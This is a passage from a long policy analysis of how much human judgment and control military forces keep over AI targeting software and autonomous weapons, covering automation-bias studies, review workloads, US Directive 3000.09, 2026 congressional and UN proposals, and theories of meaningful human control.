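Differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this concern, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections of correct advice. But that count seems to include rounds where a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. Given how well cadets did in practice, they probably agreed with the AI in most of the 229. The similar percentages for the two groups therefore don't show that training leaves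 algorithm aversion unchanged.

The cadets' adviser also differed from real systems in that it was right only half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, and anyone who noticed would have been right to ignore the advice. The cadets had no chance to build up trust in a machine that had been right 200 times in a row. Their low error rate is encouraging for people using a new tool for the first time, but it can't be applied to an analyst in the third month of a campaign.

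### Which stage can a machine take over with least harm?

Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term "degree of automation" for a combination of stage and level. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that names the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals that something is wrong. An alarm that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

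A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations between degree of automation and performance. A correlation of +1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every increase.

| Experiments | Performance in normal operation | Performance after the automation broke down |
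|---|---|---|
| All that measured it | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action | +0.68 | −0.90 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed and people had to take over. The harm was most consistent when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. One likely explanation is that people who still choose for themselves stay aware of the situation and keep practising the decision. If software marks launchers on a map and then fails, an officer who has been choosing the weapons can carry on, but one who has been approving the software's plans will find it harder.

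This is the best available evidence for keeping people in the choosing stage, but it has gaps. The correlations describe how consistently performance fell, not by how much. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four in that group did not measure performance after a breakdown. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable, but they think simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not carry over to a control room or a headquarters.

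A breakdown is also an unusual kind of failure for targeting software, and it is easy to notice because everyone knows to take over when a screen goes blank. If the software instead labels a timber lorry as a launcher, the screen looks normal, and an officer who freely chooses among five weapons will still attack a lorry. The meta-analysis supports automating analysis before choice if the main worry is that the system will stop working, but it gives much less reason to think that automated analysis is safe when its errors are hard to see.

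Evidence is also mixed for cars in which software can take over steering and speed while a driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Findings on mental workload vary, and some studies reported that it was about the same as in manual driving.

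### How many people would it take to review a thousand targets?

Even an attentive reviewer needs time. The table shows how much work it takes to review 1,000 targets in a day.

| Review time per target | Person-hours per day | People working at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 3.5 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.2 |

Keeping 14 people at work around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 42 people a day, before any allowance for breaks or leave, which a large headquarters could provide. At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through all 1,000 in less than a shift, but would have time for little more than a glance at a picture of each.

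Some Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender marked. Kahn and colleagues doubt reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders accepted. They don't say how long a review normally took.

This calculation overstates the daily work when staff have prepared many of the targets long before a strike. If they prepared 1,000 targets over 100 days, 20 minutes each would take one person only 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. In the Iran campaign, forces engaged about 30 per cent of targets in real time. At that share, 300 of 1,000 targets in a day would be urgent and would need 100 person-hours at 20 minutes each. The other 700 would still need a fresh look, because a building's use can change after the first review, as it had at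 the school in Minab. At 5 minutes each, that adds 58 person-hours, for a total of 158, enough to keep between six and seven people busy around the clock.

The value of the longer review depends on how many more errors it catches. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and a 20-minute review catches 60 of them while a 20-second review catches 5. The longer review then takes about 328 more person-hours and prevents 55 more wrong attacks, or about one for every six extra hours. These catch rates are invented, and a force would have to measure its own.

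### Do the remedies work?

An explanation helps if a reviewer can use it to find a mistake. Suppose a system labels a lorry carrying steel pipes as a launcher. The explanation "because of the long tube" doesn't help the officer catch the error, but a link to the original image lets the officer check the cab and the wheels. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review covers people working with AI in general, so its findings still need testing on targeting staff.

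Software can also display how uncertain it is. The closest military evidence is the cadets' response to the adviser's test record, which was a general label rather than a score for each aircraft. They relied more on the adviser described as well tested, although both advisers were wrong equally often, so the label influenced them without giving them useful information. A displayed score can also mislead an officer who takes it for a probability.

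A second reviewer catches many more errors if the two people work independently. If each misses 20 per cent of errors, together they miss 4 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply accepts it half the time, they miss 12 per cent. Cummings and colleagues cite a study from 2000 which found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They also describe how two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The wingman was unsure but backed the other pilot's identification of the helicopters as Iraqi. That mistake involved no software recommendation, but it is a reason to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and give the second the original images.

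A forced delay gives a person time to think and new evidence time to arrive, and it might have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The experimental evidence for delays is weaker. In the aircraft-identification test, the harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with hidden features, so we can't isolate the effect of time. Cummings and colleagues say that all the laboratory studies of automation bias they describe involved time pressure, so those studies can't show how much of the bias a delay would remove. A delay also does little harm when the target is a bridge, but it is dangerous for a ship with 20 seconds before a missile hits.

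Trainers can also plant errors in an exercise and tell people afterwards which ones they missed. In a civilian laboratory experiment in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully later. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so a crew with such training might cope better with failures than the participants in those experiments did.

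Planted errors can also measure how good a review is. If a team catches 45 of 50, its true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 per cent for errors of that kind. Planted errors that were too obvious would overstate the catch rate. In a live system, staff would also need a reliable way to remove the planted targets before they reached a weapon.

These remedies will do little if orders undermine them. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's standard procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who wrote those procedures would then be at fault for the resulting mistakes, even if no reviewer had automation bias.

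### People without software also make mistakes

Supporters of military AI reply that people also misidentify targets without software, as the F-15 pilots did by eye. The reply is fair, because a high error rate among people using software counts against the software only if they would make fewer errors without it. But the comparison requires more information than the two error rates.

A fair test of human supervision would use cases with known answers and a realistic share of real targets. It would compare people alone, software alone, and people with software, giving both groups of people the same number of working hours. It would count missed targets as well as wrong ones. Suppose software judges 1,000 vehicles and gets 80 wrong. Officers who review its answers correct 40 of those errors, but also wrongly overrule 5 per cent of the 920 correct answers, which adds 46 errors. The total is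 then 86, more than the software made alone. The review may still be worthwhile, depending on which errors it removed and added. For example, preventing 40 attacks on civilian lorries would outweigh delaying attacks on 46 launchers.

Software can lower the error rate and still increase the number of wrong attacks if it lets a force attack more targets. If it cuts the share of attacks on wrong targets from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but lets the force attack 1,000 targets a day instead of 50, wrong attacks rise from 5 a day to 60. A commander who needed to strike all 1,000 anyway would compare the 60 with the 100 that people alone would have got wrong. If the force attacks the extra 950 only because the software has made them easy to find, the better comparison is with the 5 wrong attacks it would have made without the software.

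The test would also have to last long enough for people to get used to the software, and include failures they haven't been warned about. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers, who may respond differently from cadets. Such tests are easier to run on a training range, where the organisers know which vehicles are launchers, than in a war, where the attacker often has to judge for itself whether it chose the right target.

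## What do current rules require of the human?

No treaty in force contains a general rule that a person must approve each attack. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever software they use. American policy adds requirements for weapons that select their own targets, but very few for software that proposes targets to people. In 2026 members of Congress, an AI company and more than 100 governments tried to set stricter limits, but by early December these efforts had produced no new binding rule.

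### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. However, most governments, including the US government, accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

| Duty | What it requires | What the officer has to ask about the missile launcher |
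|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Is the vehicle a launcher or a timber lorry? |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Does destroying this launcher now justify the likely deaths in the house beside it? |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful | Is there time for another image, a smaller weapon or a better moment? |

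The protocol does not set a probability threshold for how sure an officer must be before attacking. In the earlier example, a vehicle with a score of 0.90 had only about an 8 per cent chance of being a launcher, so an officer who attacked on such scores alone would be wrong about 11 times in 12. If there is doubt about whether a place such as a house or a school is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. But this presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt. The old database entry for the school in Minab listed a military site, so an officer who read nothing else would have had no reason to doubt that it was one.

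Software that ranks targets does not assess proportionality, even if it subtracts points for civilian deaths. Suppose a vehicle gets 95 points because it has a 0.95 probability of being a launcher, and the software subtracts 5 points for each of the ten civilians expected to die in the attack. The vehicle scores 45. If staff ask for 50 targets and the software has only 40 candidates, the vehicle will be on the list, although nobody has judged whether ten deaths are excessive for one launcher. A ranking only compares targets, but the law requires a separate judgment about each attack. A ceiling such as the 20 civilian deaths that an Israeli order allowed in October 2023 can't replace that judgment either, because even two deaths might be excessive for a target of little value.

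The duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances. Staff can easily get a fresh image of a bridge that has been on a target list for 100 days, but they may not be able to get one of a launcher that will leave in five minutes. Better software can therefore make the duty more demanding. Once a program can compare a database entry with a recent photograph in ten seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue there was no time to check. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran applied much the same reasoning when it faulted the United States over the outdated record for Minab.

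The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they made the decision. This rule becomes harder to apply when software selects the information they see. If an AI agent leaves out the only report that casts doubt on the target, a court would have to decide whether that report was reasonably available to an officer who could have opened it but had no reason to.

The protocol addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise says that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgments. A commander who sends out a drone that picks its own targets must therefore judge in advance whether its attacks in a given area and period will be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also holds that the duties belong to people, but it has called for a binding treaty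 on autonomous weapons. In a paper for treaty members, ICRC (2025) argued that these weapons involve a loss of human control and judgment, which makes it harder to comply with the law.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023, defines the three American categories of weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander might meet the standard by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target before launch, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards.

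Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the first review, they examine the design and the plans for testing it. The design must take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, that trained operators can readily understand its display, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves badly. Lawyers must also have finished their review.

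The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. It calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable", which under the directive does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Suppose the reviewers would accept one wrong attack in 500. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone meets this standard, testers would need about 1,500 attacks in a row without a mistake, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. Few programmes could afford that many live trials, so simulation would have to supply much of the evidence. A software update could also change how the drone behaves and make earlier results unreliable, which is why the directive requires more testing after changes.

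Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second and third are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles, or uncrewed vehicles, against equipment such as incoming missiles. The fourth kind uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include jamming a drone. All four still need testing and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

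These rules also cover small software edits, such as one that lets a drone attack if 60 seconds pass without approval. That edit would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so it would need a senior review unless the drone was used only for defensive tasks that the rules exempt. Commanders may not make such a change without specific approval. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

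### Software that proposes targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so on the usual reading it doesn't cover Maven or other software that finds and ranks targets. A broader reading is possible, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as including related equipment. But a House committee has proposed extending the directive to planning software, which suggests that its members don't think the present text covers it.

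The strike on the school in Minab shows how much falls outside the directive. People had approved the target, so the Tomahawks would probably count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The directive set no maximum age for the database record, no standard for Maven's ranking and no minimum time for staff to check the result. Everyone involved still had a duty under the law of armed conflict to take precautions. But that duty doesn't specify which warnings a software team should build, and investigators usually examine compliance only after people have died.

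The Pentagon has general guidelines for AI, which cover targeting software as well as weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In an October 2026 review, GAO examined how ten projects, chosen from more than 300 that the Pentagon is building, applied these tenets. The ten included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ, GAO surveyed one official from each project.

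Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three were unsure about continuous monitoring. Six said they had identified risks in using the project in operations. A team that looks for risks should expect to find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign, and the other four may not have looked hard enough. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

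Ten projects are too few to describe the whole programme. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines, but only three were filled in February 2026, which is one person for every 100 projects or more.

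GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staff shortage and clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI regulation. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, and neither recommendation would make them binding. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to the country than "imperfect alignment".

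### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a further review every year. No revised text had appeared in public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it, although it did release the 2023 version. Until a new version is published, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

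The memorandum only hints at what the revision might say. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that respects the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A system would meet that definition if a person on the loop could watch it and stop it, even without approving its actions beforehand. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't require the Pentagon to drop it. It separately orders a policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, that could in principle cover targeting software.

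Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly forces, including attacks that follow recommendations from AI decision-support systems. The Patriot losses of 2003 make this concern credible. Gallego also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and warned that an enemy might provoke an accident to make a host country close its bases. Just Security recommended a narrower revision that would update the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

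The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported in June could affect daily work sooner than a new directive. It has a chapter on AI initiating actions while people monitor them. Doctrine guides how staff plan and fight, but it doesn't exempt a weapon from the directive. A drone still needs a senior review or an exemption before AI can use it to start an attack. The directive doesn't apply when AI sends a surveillance drone to look again, adds a building to the target list or drafts a strike order, because the systems that do these things aren't weapons. A headquarters could therefore follow most of the new chapter without a senior review.

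### Proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Two committees of Congress have tried to fill parts of this gap through the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would turn the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it by rewriting a directive. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if the system failed. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

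If that last requirement covered Maven, it would give investigators information they lack in the Minab case, where nobody has published the school's score or the reasons for it. The draft also sets up a central record of failures and near misses, so an entry about a battery that almost fired by mistake could warn other crews before anyone was killed. But the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing, and stricter tests would be of little use without people to run them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely supports the department's wider use of AI agents.

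The House version has fewer detailed requirements but covers more of the planning process. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The text lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. A program that ranks targets would clearly qualify. One that summarises intelligence reports probably would too, if officers act on the summaries, but one that schedules aircraft maintenance probably would not. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "materially".

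Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a big change. In traditional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender also favoured oversight, but he worried that Congress would be slow to relax the limits as the software improved. Annual reviews could partly address his concern if someone tests the software between them.

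Neither proposal had become law by the end of November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, and that disputes over spending and Iran made its future uncertain. Later that month, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a joint version. That version could combine the Senate's requirements with the House's wider scope, or the House's weaker requirements with the Senate's narrower scope.

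If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends, the bill lapses and members must reintroduce it. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. He co-wrote the bill on which the Senate text is based, so the proposal would have a powerful sponsor in the next Congress. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

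### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit

A supplier can also try to decide when a person must take over from its software. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company and ordered the removal of Anthropic's model, Claude, within six months.

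The standard "any lawful use" is less restrictive than the Pentagon's own directive. No treaty or American statute bans fully autonomous weapons as such, and the directive is a policy that the department can waive or rewrite. A company that accepts the standard therefore relies on the Pentagon to keep its present rules.

Anthropic's safeguard would have required a person's decision only at the end of the process, by ruling out weapons that attack without one. Officers could still have approved targets based on a summary that Claude had written, and summarising was reportedly much of Claude's work in the Iran campaign.

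The government argues that commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders. A supplier able to switch off a model during a battle could also get soldiers killed. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or substantially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

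That argument is strong against a hidden off switch, but weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign. A manufacturer that sells a crane for loads up to 10 tonnes does not take control of the building site. An AI company may know of faults that make its model unfit to choose targets alone, and a buyer who disagrees can test the model or buy from another company. The government's best reply is that "unfit" can cover a moral objection as well as a technical one, and that only a few companies make the most capable models, so switching may leave it much worse off. A contract could promise uninterrupted service and still list excluded uses, but the "any lawful use" policy rules out that compromise.

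Limits set by suppliers are also an unreliable safeguard for everyone else. They last only as long as the contract, and a competitor can win the business by not imposing them. A supplier may be unable to see how a military uses its model on a classified network, so it may not learn that its limits have been broken.

### The American and Chinese understandings

The narrowest international commitment covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy. It recommends that officials from both sides work out what the commitment means in practice, which they had not done by May 2026.

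A president relies on warnings that others have prepared. Suppose software wrongly reports 20 incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the final decision, as the two leaders promised, but would be responding to the software's false report. The US Senate draft has a similar gap. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

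According to the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions beyond those about nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that, under their agreement, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also described the agreement more broadly, as covering any military decision that AI makes. The broader rule would apply to each interceptor that a warship fires, while a rule for major operations might apply only a few times a year.

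Even the narrower version leaves its main terms undefined. Nobody has said publicly how large an operation must be to count as "major", or whether a cyber attack could qualify. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every target, or that a president orders a war and software makes the remaining decisions. The campaign against Iran would meet the second meaning no matter how little time people spent on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. The word "launched" also seems to exclude decisions made after an operation begins.

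Bessent spoke only for the American side, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times includes no statement from Beijing, so it doesn't show whether China accepts either of his versions. Even with an agreed text, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos from a satellite photograph, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single instruction in its software. CNAS acknowledges that Beijing has a poor record of keeping promises, such as a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. It still sees value in talks because they could help each side tell an accident from an attack, for example if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's.

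### The UN talks after November 2026

A treaty could bind many more countries, and governments have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that are excessively harmful or indiscriminate. An expert group met twice in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its task was to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. ThePrint reported that the draft discussed in March required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Like "appropriate levels" in the American directive, this wording lets the amount of control vary with the situation. But it adds "control", which suggests that judgment before launch may not be enough.

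The group made some progress on definitions. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that nearly 130 states agreed in September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, although the text was not public at first. The group's final report also contains "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes as a possible basis for a year of treaty negotiations.

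The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. After talks that ran overnight into 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. More than 100 states supported a new treaty, but the members decide by consensus, so a few of them can block it.

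The ICRC told the expert group in August that its draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. It wants the treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict, and also those designed to target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). A ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people would be stricter than American policy, which allows them if they pass the senior review. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because the same drone may be predictable over open sea and unpredictable in a town.

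The United States opposed binding rules and has preferred voluntary principles. CNAS counts 54 other countries that support the framework the United States launched in 2023. Russia also opposes a treaty and has long argued that existing law is enough. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to prevent stricter limits. Ukraine, which uses drones with terminal guidance against Russian forces, was among the states that supported a treaty or were willing to accept one.

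China's position lies between these camps. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A 2022 Chinese working paper listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A drone with a working abort command would fall outside such a ban even if it selected every target itself and its supervisor had two seconds to react. China could therefore sign a treaty that used its definition and keep most of the weapons that the ICRC wants to prohibit.

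States that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent has a veto. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Several European countries have since left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could lose members for the same reason, especially those that expect to fight an enemy who never signed it.

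## Where should decisions pass between machine and human?

Existing rules leave armed forces plenty of room to choose where decisions pass between machine and human. People who argue about this mostly defend one of four answers: a person approves every attack, a person supervises the machine and can stop it, a person sets limits before the machine starts, or the people who design, test, plan for and use the weapon share control. A force can combine all four, so the disagreement is over which ones it may leave out.

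### A person approves every attack

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon that a person should make every lethal decision in close ground combat. He accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But a child crouching by a road in a war zone could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to tell which by inferring intent and reading social cues. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and Ramos does not think more data or computing power will turn that into judgment. Pentagon officials say that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

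The best objection to leaving the decision with a person comes from Ramos's own experience. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in the same place. He authorised his men to fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, so a machine should inform the decision and a person should still make it. This is a good argument for better information, but it doesn't show that people make fewer fatal mistakes than software. Showing that would require comparing both on the same scenes.

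### A person supervises and can veto

Navies already rely on human supervision for guns that defend ships at close range. *Hyperwar*, an explainer from about 2021 by the think tank American Security Project, gives the example of the American Phalanx, which in autonomous mode finds targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires, though a person can intervene. For cyber operations, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes to score systems on whether people can understand, predict, audit and override them, and have time to do so. The ability to override counts most.

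A veto works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A supervisor who looks away from an automated gun for ten seconds has in effect approved whatever it did in that time. But a supervisor who is too slow to stop one shot may still stop the next. Suppose a faulty gun fires at friendly aircraft, and one passes every five minutes. A supervisor who needs a minute to understand the problem and switch off the gun can't save the first aircraft, but saves the other 11 that would have passed within the hour. Supervision helps much less if the first mistake is a catastrophe, or if a thousand drones make the same mistake at once.

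### A person sets limits beforehand

The ICRC holds the strictest version of this position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and keep them away from civilians. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them, so the limits would not replace a human veto.

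Commanders who use a weapon that strikes when an object triggers it don't know which object that will be, so they have to judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. A commander who launches a drone able to strike ten times therefore has to judge ten attacks before take-off.

Tight limits on area and time make that judgement possible. Suppose civilian lorries that the drone could mistake for its target appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The drone would meet an average of 0.1 lorries in 10 square kilometres over half an hour, which gives it about a 10 per cent chance of meeting at least one. It would meet an average of ten in 100 square kilometres over five hours. According to the ICRC's earlier statement, *Autonomous weapons*, such limits are meant to allow human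 judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack", and a commander who expects the drone to meet ten lorries is hardly judging a specific attack.

Critics can object that no limit anticipates everything that changes after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that soldiers borrow, which is a military target only while they use it. A similar truck may be carrying families away from the fighting. The ICRC proposes ruling out such targets altogether. That would put armies at some disadvantage, because supply trucks are worth attacking. Some mistakes would also remain possible, such as an attack on a captured tank that the drone's own side is now driving.

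The ICRC says its limits reflect present practice, since forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, with few civilians around and an operator watching. It also reports that militaries are loosening these constraints. A government could take this as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly, or as a sign that other governments won't accept one.

A 2023 chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that a commander record the limits in "advance control directives" before the weapon is deployed. These directives would help establish who is morally and legally responsible for what the weapon does.

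### Control is spread over design, testing, planning and use

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave this position its standard form in 2018. They set two conditions, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021). Tracking means that the system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack.

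Tracking also requires more than obedience. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to respond to more distant ones. The missiles that struck the school in Minab seem to have gone where planners sent them. But planners attacked the building because they believed it was military, and nothing in the process responded to the fact that it was not. The attack would therefore fail the tracking condition, even though it would satisfy a rule that only requires a person's approval.

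The danger is that everyone can blame someone else. The engineer met the specification, the tester approved last year's version, the planner relied on the test and the officer relied on the plan. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) acknowledges that tracing is difficult when several people and ordinary subsystems contribute to an outcome. Defenders can reply that the tracing condition requires somebody who understood the system, so a long list of contributors does not satisfy it. A force could name one person to answer for the age of the database, another for the weight given to civilian deaths, and so on.

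Testing also has to continue after purchase. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, suggests a new legal review might follow whenever a supplier updates or replaces the model behind a targeting tool. Without one, the officer who approves a strike could be relying on a review of software that has since been updated or replaced.

### Meaningful human control as an argument

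Supporters of a treaty often demand "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debates on autonomous weapons and broadly means that a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. In September 2025, 42 states argued for it in the UN expert group. The Cove compares the wording of Australia's allies: the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "clear human responsibility". The Cove calls the three phrases siblings because the same law of armed conflict applies under all of them.

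Human control is meaningful only if it is more than nominal. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares a weapon's operator to a novice archer who wants to hit the bullseye but can't guide the arrow there and shoots without considering the wind. An officer who approves a target without knowing how often the software is wrong in that region is in a similar position, even if the officer controls the firing button. On this view, control depends as much on knowing how reliable the weapon is as on having a switch.

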